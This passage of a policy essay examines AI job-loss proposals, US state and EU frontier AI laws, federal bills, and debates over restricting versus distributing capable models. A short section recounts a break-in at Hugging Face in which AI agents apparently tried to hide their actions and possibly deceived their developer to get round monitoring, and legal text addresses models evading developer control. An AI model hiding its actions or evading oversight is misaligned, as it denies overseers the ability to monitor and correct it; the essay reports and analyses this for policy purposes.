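Amodei's June proposals begin with tracking, because governments have kinds of data that Anthropic doesn't. He then suggests incentives to keep people in work. Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who has to take a lower-paid job. If a translator earning $60,000 could find only a $45,000 job, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay her $7,500 a year for a limited time. Retention incentives give tax credits to employers that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them. If AI permanently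 reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, such as a universal basic income, and fund it by taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax.

Anthropic's framework ties these measures to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would introduce wage insurance and retention credits, and give more people investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and help people who had exhausted them. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it might need permanent income support and new taxes, possibly including a levy on AI use. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Wage insurance has worked fairly well in the United States but less well in Canada and Germany, and retention credits can keep unproductive companies in business.

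These tools don't fit the evidence well. A 22-year-old who has never been hired has no previous wage to insure and no employer to retain her. The investment accounts could reach her, but they grow slowly, and direct payments for people who can't find a first job start only at the 10% stage. Unemployment is also a poor trigger because the harm has so far appeared mostly as fewer job openings. Anthropic does recommend watching other signals, including underemployment, which might capture graduates working in warehouses.

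OpenAI released its own blueprint on superintelligence in April 2026 and discussed it at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). The ideas included benefits that follow workers from job to job, help for people changing jobs, new tax models and wider access to computing power. Altman called them early ideas to start a discussion, and argued that the public makes better decisions when it has longer to debate them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, expects AI to make food, housing and healthcare so much cheaper that society could afford to provide them to everyone. He said developers have "a special responsibility" to help build policies that spread the benefits. This is a decent aim, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to a specific sum or deadline.

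| Proposal | Who pays | Who must act | What the company commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking job loss (Anthropic) | Taxpayers, and companies that have to report | Statistical agencies, employers and AI developers | Its Economic Index, and support for reporting rules that would bind it too |
| Wage insurance (Anthropic) | The government, which may recover some of the cost | Congress | Financial backing for the framework, amount unstated |
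| Retention incentives (Anthropic) | Taxpayers, through tax credits | Congress and employers | The same backing, plus training for business customers |
| Long-term income support (Anthropic) | AI companies or investors, through taxes | Congress | To pay its "fair share", with no figure |
| Portable benefits and help between jobs (OpenAI) | Presumably taxpayers, under new tax models | Governments | A general responsibility to help build such policies |

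Suppose AI cost 7.5 million workers $20,000 each per year, the invented figures used earlier to compare job loss with an attack. Replacing half the lost pay would cost $75 billion a year. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks very fast growth would make this affordable. "Policymakers should get ready to spend," he says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). But tax revenue wouldn't rise in proportion to growth. In the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to capital, which the United States taxes more lightly than labour, as Anthropic acknowledges in its framework. So Clark's plan depends on Congress first agreeing to tax capital more.

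### Slowing down and paying up

Governments would carry out most of the measures that both companies propose. An obvious complaint is that the developers keep the revenue while the public pays for the damage. Anthropic replies that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to firms that don't.

This is a good argument against withholding a model, but the complaint is about money. A developer can pay for retraining or put shares into workers' investment accounts without slowing down. Paying would put it at a real disadvantage to rivals that don't, but a much smaller one than refusing to sell. Amodei says Anthropic has already pledged to absorb a similar cost, the rise in electricity prices caused by data centres. Its promise to pay a fair share for displacement is much vaguer.

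There are better reasons not to make developers pay the full cost of job loss. A translation agency that leaves junior posts empty saves the wages, and its clients may get cheaper translations, so a charge on developers alone would miss much of the gain. A broad tax on capital would also reach the agency's owners, and it would not require working out whose model replaced which junior translator, which nobody can currently do.

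Anthropic also says it tries to help customers do more with the staff they have. In its own interviews, many of those customers reported hiring less, which suggests that this effort has had limited success. Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement if they applied to every firm, but only once disruption reached the level it associates with 10% unemployment. At that level, it says, tens of millions of American families would be affected.

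Strict rules adopted while unemployment is 4.2% could block changes that raise pay and create work, which is a reason to wait. But a company that believes only uniform rules can help has good reason to push for designing them now. Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter urging policymakers to study AI's economic effects and build guardrails before AI transforms the economy.

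### Would pacing save jobs?

Amodei's plan to pace the frontier would slow improvements in what models can do, but job loss also depends on how quickly employers adopt the models they already have. Anton Korinek, the lead author of the scenarios, told NPR that an amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Even in the substantial scenario, employers still do most knowledge work without AI in 2030, which leaves them plenty of room to adopt it further. Even if all development stopped tomorrow, the translation agency could go on leaving junior posts empty for years.

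Slower change would still help people find new work. Suppose 10 million people have to change occupation and each needs a year to find a job. If the job losses are spread evenly over four years, 2.5 million people are out of work at any one time. If they are spread over eight years, 1.25 million are. Just as many people lose their old careers, but fewer compete for the same vacancies, and colleges and benefit offices have longer to adapt. However, the economy would also grow more slowly, which would reduce the tax revenue that Clark hopes to spend.

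Pacing would probably matter most in the extreme scenario, because that scenario depends on AI improving itself, which is what Amodei most wants to slow down. A measure meant to prevent loss of control could therefore also prevent the worst job losses. It would do much less for graduates looking for a first job now, because their prospects depend on how employers use models already on sale.

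## Which fears the law has adopted

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI, and all three define the danger much as the companies' safety frameworks do. The laws' definitions cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave out job loss, emotional dependence and the decline of public debate. The European Union's rules cover slightly more. The newest proposals in Congress would let the US government do far more about a dangerous model, but they add little to the list of dangers.

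### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

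- It gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

In the act's opening findings, the legislature attributes catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions". This is the old division between misuse and accident, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised in 2019 for leaving out structural harm.

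The definition also overlaps with the criteria OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track. The single-incident rule has much the same effect as OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The act excludes information already available in similar form elsewhere, much as OpenAI excludes harms that aren't "net new". This is probably not a coincidence, since the legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and it built the law around those frameworks.

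Job loss fails nearly every part of the definition. It does not happen in a single incident or involve any of the listed acts, and it would be hard to argue that future wages are property. Suicides after long conversations with a chatbot could exceed 50 and still not count, because each would be a separate event.

The wording leaves a gap even for catastrophic misuse. A model only has to help with weapons to be covered, but it has to carry out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision. The cyberattack clause would therefore seem to exclude a criminal who directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, even if the damage reached $5 billion. It would probably cover a criminal who gave an AI agent the target and left it to work unsupervised.

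A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Breaking the framework counts as a violation, so although the state can't stop a release, it can now penalise a company for ignoring its own conditions for release. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

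New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what its model can do.

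Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The law's main addition is a yearly outside audit from 2028. In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. A company could pass every audit without examining whether its users were becoming dependent on its chatbot.

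California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies covered as the technology changes. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's regulator can recommend any change to that state's law, so it is freer to suggest adding a slow harm.

### A $2 billion fraud

Fraud is a good test of the definition because it has features of both kinds of worst case. Suppose criminals use an AI model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people. The $2 billion total is twice California's threshold, and stolen money clearly counts as lost property. But the fraud would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, for two separate reasons.

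The act requires the harm to come from a single incident. It doesn't define "incident", but a million phone calls over a year look like a million incidents, each causing one 500,000th of the harm needed to meet the threshold. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have been easier to satisfy, although that draft also set the casualty figure at 100 people instead of 50. A court comparing the two versions could reasonably conclude that the legislature meant to leave out long-running schemes.

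The other reason is human supervision. The list includes theft "by false pretense", but only if the model acts without meaningful oversight. Criminals who choose the victims, write the script and collect the money are overseeing the model, and the act does not require the overseer to be honest.

| Version of the fraud | Single incident? | Listed act? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang makes a million calls over a year with cloned voices | Probably not | No, because people direct the model | No |
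| An unsupervised AI agent makes the same calls over a year | Doubtful | Yes, theft by false pretense | Probably not |
| An unsupervised AI agent empties a million bank accounts in one night | Probably | Yes, a cyberattack or theft | Probably |

In each case, the victims lose the same amount, the gang is breaking the law, and the act doesn't affect the victims' other legal rights. But the developer wouldn't have to cover the first kind of fraud in its safety framework or report it to the state as a critical safety incident. Even in the last case, where the developer has to assess and manage the risk, the state can't make it withhold the model.

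### Europe's longer list

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk", which it defines to include harm to "society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. It lists four risks that developers must always assess: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers are also expected to look for other risks.

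The European Code seems to have changed at least one company's list of risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, but a year later it listed harmful manipulation, a partly diffuse fear, in its published governance framework. The legal duty under the Code is the most likely reason, since California's law doesn't mention manipulation.

The Code defines manipulation fairly narrowly, as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. That would cover a propaganda campaign but probably not a chatbot that slowly replaces someone's friends. Someone could argue that "society as a whole" includes mass unemployment, but they would have to show that the risk came from a model's particular capabilities rather than from employers' decisions.

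None of the three American state laws lets a regulator block a model because of harm it might cause, whether sudden or slow. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. Since systemic risk includes harm to society, the Commission could in principle use this power against a diffuse harm. It would have a much stronger case over manipulation, which the Code names, than over lost jobs.

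### What the developers asked for

Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three state acts. In 2023 and 2024, he says, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. He therefore preferred to make companies disclose what they were doing and to legislate more precisely later. By June 2026, Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had persuaded him that it was time for more precise laws.

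Amodei's June proposal is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration and would limit the government's blocking power to four risks. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects would test the largest models. He also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The aviation comparison suits his list of risks because a regulator can ground an aircraft that might crash but isn't expected to ground one for putting railway workers out of a job. He adds that future systems may resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, in which case the rules should get stricter.

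Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. The draft left out automated research, the fourth item on Amodei's June list. It would also have overridden some state laws and let developers pay the evaluators who tested their models, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

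Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That could happen if a list of permitted reasons for blocking a model came to exclude all others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after similar complaints from safety advocates.

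In November Amodei set out what he thinks a federal law should contain at a minimum. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people.
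5. The whole industry paces the frontier.

Amodei had also changed his position on state laws. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He adds that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Allowing such lawsuits may matter more for slow harms than any of the five principles. A user who can show that a company carelessly encouraged her dependence might win damages even if the harm doesn't count as catastrophic, though a lawsuit is much less useful to someone an employer never hired.

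Mowshowitz agrees that states should stay free to regulate frontier models, but he is open to federal law overriding theirs on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, which he treats as ordinary regulatory questions. States could therefore lose their independence over several of the slower risks while keeping it over catastrophic ones.

In 2026, OpenAI has been less specific about blocking powers than Altman was in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Its April blueprint on superintelligence was mainly about sharing the gains. Altman and Brockman's November essay is more unusual, because a law that adopted its limits on superintelligence would restrict models partly to preserve individual agency, which is a diffuse concern. Anthropic's proposals are much closer to legislative text.

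### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress put forward three major proposals in late 2026, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

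| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, with power to block release and limit the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Schiff | Independent organisations | A company needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
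| Revised FRONTIER Act, by Representative Trahan | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes close to the licensing that Altman once requested. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the government has some practical influence over releases before any of these bills passes. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

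The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, and the only one with a Republican backer. It would let federal officials cap how fast a developer's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in their development. Officials could therefore ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, although Amodei thinks the danger could become severe within a year.

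These powers are large, but they appear to rest on the familiar fears. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the emergency authority is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs lists what is at risk as public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and "the systems we all depend on". On a generous reading, those systems could include the job market, but harm to the job market would not count as an immediate danger.

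### Separate laws for slow harms

Legislators have mostly addressed diffuse harms in laws other than the frontier laws. Two weeks after SB 53, California enacted SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue, which they can't do under the three state frontier laws. Only an attorney general can enforce those, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's AI laws therefore give victims of a companion chatbot a more direct remedy than they give victims of a catastrophe.

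The main proposal on jobs is to count the losses. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter the layoffs caused by AI and the positions they decided not to fill because of it. The second requirement is more useful, since most of the harm measured so far comes from jobs that employers never advertised. The reports would still depend on how employers explain their decisions, and a small translation agency would probably not have to file one.

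One federal draft briefly covered both kinds of harm. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft whose subjects included workforce effects and audits of frontier developers, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*. Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill. In a statement carried by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he presented it as protection from "catastrophic risk". Splitting a long bill is often sensible, because opponents of one part can block the rest, but it also means the frontier safety rules could pass while the workforce measures are delayed.

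### How short should the list be?

A company can more easily know what the law requires when the list of harms is short. When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). No test before release can predict customers' later hiring decisions, so a law that punished a developer for them would do so almost at random.

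A short list also limits what officials can do with their power. An official who could block a model for damaging public debate could also block one whose answers embarrassed the government. The official might do so sincerely, because people easily mistake opinions they dislike for manipulation. Judging whether a model can break into a bank leaves much less room for politics. Amodei adds, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well. This argument applies especially to deciding which jobs a country should automate.

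One argument against the present lists is that they are too narrow even for the dangers they are supposed to cover. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or an injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic damage, so only the fourth kind, which concerns models that deceive their developers to get round controls or monitoring, could have required OpenAI to report it. The agents tried to hide what they had done, but a lawyer could dispute whether they were deceiving OpenAI and whether this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A law meant to give early warning should make clear whether such an incident must be reported.

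Requiring an imminent danger, as Anthropic's October draft did, can also exclude slow harms, which may never be imminent because each day looks much like the last. Amodei's June essay explains why early AI regulation was risky by citing the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is at least as good a reason to worry about a legal system that has no way of responding to gradual harm.

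The arguments about certainty and arbitrary power are strong against letting the government block a model, but much weaker against letting it require information. For example, a law could require large developers to publish how many heavy users show signs of dependence, in the same reports where they now summarise catastrophic risks. A company would know whether it had complied, and officials would gain no control over the model's answers. California could also restore the words "scheme, or course of conduct" to its definition, which would then cover an AI agent that defrauds a million people over a year. The definition would still exclude a fall in hiring, such as companies employing fewer translators, because that isn't on its list.

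## Where the two fears compete

The new frontier safety laws cover catastrophe and leave out most slow harms, roughly as critics of the AI companies had feared. These critics say that talk of disaster distracts people from the harm AI already does. In June 2023, weeks after company leaders signed the statement on extinction, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, quotes its claim that frightening stories about extinction "are not constructive".

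The two fears could compete for public attention, researchers or money. A policy that protects people from one danger could also expose them to the other.

### What frightening headlines do

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that warnings of existential risk draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw five headlines on a single theme: AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across themes. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

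The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe. The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, with 3,000 British and American participants. Those who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. When they repeated the experiment with 4,800 Americans, the difference disappeared.

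*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants read a few headlines once, while critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers eight out of ten, whereas a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose. They were members of the public, so their answers can't show how companies or legislators set priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding and regulation as open questions. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the more careful claim that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

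*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public for long. If this is right, a campaigner who mainly fears extinction has a practical reason to talk about jobs.

It is harder to show that institutions have been distracted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. In one version, critics have to show that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, and that this drew effort away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it could also explain the talk of extinction.

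The policy record is mixed on whether attention to catastrophic risk crowds out attention to diffuse harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as weapons, and California has a law on companion chatbots as well as SB 53. The clearest sign of crowding out is Obernolte's move from a broad draft to a narrower bill on catastrophic risk. But the workforce measures he left out might have stalled anyway, because they cost more and divide the parties more.

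### What corporate researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them, mostly before release.

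Only 4% of the companies' papers, compared with 6% of the universities', dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk once a model is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted eight corporate papers on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behavioural papers, corporate or academic, covered addiction to AI or relationships with it.

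The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, and only about 16% of their papers concerned safety or reliability at all. Much of that work also improves the product, since a model that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. The list of high-risk areas includes neither unemployment nor biological weapons, so the study can't be used to compare research on the two fears directly.

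The study also has technical limits. Strauss and colleagues used AI models to classify papers, and their keyword search of titles and abstracts misses papers that use other terms. They had no abstract for 92 papers and didn't search Meta's website. Their sample ends in March 2025, before OpenAI began testing for emotional reliance and before most of Anthropic's research on jobs.

Commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk have both been blamed for the gap in AI companies' published research on problems such as dependence. Companies have a commercial reason not to publish because records of how people use their products may reveal manipulation or bias, and a plaintiff could use those records in court. If this is the main reason, companies wouldn't publish more about dependence even if they stopped studying catastrophe. The paper counts don't show which explanation matters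 more.

Staff numbers, computing power and budgets would be a better measure than papers, but developers disclose them only partly. OpenAI uses a good deal of computing power to monitor its models, but it would probably otherwise have used the computers to train or sell more models rather than to study loneliness. Grants offer a little evidence against crowding out. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. This is only one funder and one recipient, but the larger second grant doesn't suggest that support collapsed.

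### Control against distribution

The conflict over policy is more serious. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak places measures on an axis from control to distribution. Control restricts the strongest models, and knowledge of how to build them, to governments and trusted companies. Distribution gives many people access and makes the work of governments and AI laboratories more open. Control makes an attack harder, but it also gives a few people an advantage over everyone else.

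That advantage could be political as well as economic. A government that wants to persecute its opponents now needs the help of thousands of officials, some of whom may leak the plan or resign. Barak points out that AI systems given the same task wouldn't do either. He would give strong models to oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens, so that they can keep up with the government they are watching. He doesn't want to build models that leak secrets when they disapprove, because he thinks people should make such decisions. He works for OpenAI, which sells wide access to AI and so could benefit from his proposal.

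The table shows how the choice works for a model that is good at hacking.

| Who can use the model | Attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, on their own computers | Can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model | Get privacy, customisation and independence from the developer |
| Anyone, through the developer | Face refusals, monitoring and bans | Can buy much the same tools as a large company, on the developer's terms |
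| Selected defenders | Have to wait for a comparable model or steal this one | Depend on whom the developer chooses to protect first |
| The developer and the government | Have to wait or steal it | Can't match, or easily check, what those two do with it |

The first row describes open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, writing for the research group Epoch AI, Barry gave a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

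This limits what a developer can achieve by choosing its customers. In June, Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three simulated networks with fairly strong defences. Anthropic's restriction therefore delayed public access to a comparable model by about five months.

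Nathan Lambert, who favours open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since reached about that level, and a month after its release he saw little sign of new harm. Then, in October, a wave of critical security flaws appeared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous and that "fine" may understate the expense and hard work ahead. He cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still need to get people to visit the site.

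The lack of a disaster so far only partly supports Lambert. The warnings may have been exaggerated, or the defenders who got Mythos Preview early may have fixed enough flaws to prevent one. If the model had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before most of those flaws were fixed.

Restricting access to closed models also hurts defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that serious attackers will avoid a service that monitors them and use a downloaded model with its safety training removed. A hospital's small security team would probably rather pay for a monitored service. If developers withhold their best hacking tools from both attackers and the hospital, the hospital may lose more. Saxe would make those tools widely available to customers, with monitoring and quick action against abuse.

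Barak's argument works better for software than for biology. Software companies can use a model to find flaws in their own products before release, and they can distribute a repair in hours, but nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly. Barak is also less sure that defenders have the advantage in biology, although he expects restrictions on models to do little more there than delay the danger. A single policy can therefore allow wide access to hacking tools and tightly limit advice on pathogens.

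### What to do with the extra months

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should put most of their effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects "nonproliferation", the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Against phishing, for example, they would rely on email filters and browser warnings instead of trying to build a model that can't write a deceptive email. Against biological weapons, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

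Critics of nonproliferation argue that it depends too much on a single barrier. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive, and one stolen model could still defeat it. Concentration also creates a technical danger, because a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows.

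Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience includes a free press and fair labour markets, which would be valuable against slow harms even if no attack ever came. They expect that, if AI develops like earlier technologies, harms such as inequality, mass job losses in particular occupations and the erosion of trust will matter far more than an AI takeover.

The weakness of resilience is that it depends on governments. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the US government isn't known for the necessary competence. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience because they think restrictions would gain a few months at most. But their plan could leave people unprotected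 until government improves.

The best reply on misuse is that those few months are valuable. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that permanent restriction will fail, because an ability gets much cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the delay before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" that governments can use to strengthen power companies' security, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Limited restrictions lengthen the buffer, and so does better forecasting, which lets the work start earlier.

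If a hospital needs eight months to replace its vulnerable equipment and attackers will have a capable open-weight model in five, the hospital will be exposed for three months. Three more months of restriction would close the gap, but only if the hospital starts work immediately. Toner warns that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

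Her position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the labels suggest. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued for combining adaptation with efforts to influence which models developers build and how these spread. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much freedom to give up for each extra month, and the answer depends on whether anyone will use the time. Barak thinks it might go unused, because governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have been slow on climate change, and AI could turn out to be more like climate change.

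None of this helps much if the attacker is an AI system far more capable than its defenders. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares ordinary defences to good passwords, which stop a common criminal but not a determined intelligence agency. Toner also says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor call that risk speculative because its true probability might be zero. The AI Futures Project replies that people dismissed the coming pandemic in early 2020 because it, too, depended on unproven assumptions.

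The two sides disagree about how widely AI should be distributed largely because they disagree about how capable it will become. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open releases but concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Barak notes that a slowdown, by contrast, could protect today's leading companies from new competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that had already tested a bomb.

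### Who gains from a warning

The leading companies would be among those to benefit if governments chose to control AI, which is one reason to suspect their warnings about catastrophe. Another is that a warning can serve as an advertisement. If a developer announces that its model can break into every major operating system, customers learn that the model is also exceptionally good at programming. Job warnings can have the same effect, since an employer who hears that AI will replace half of junior staff also learns how much it might save on wages.

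Quartz made this charge against Amodei's January 2026 essay. It conceded that he may be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude the same day. The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic updates Claude so often that many of its essays will appear close to an update. The stronger point is that Amodei describes the money in AI as a trap that stops anyone from slowing down, while his own company keeps earning it.

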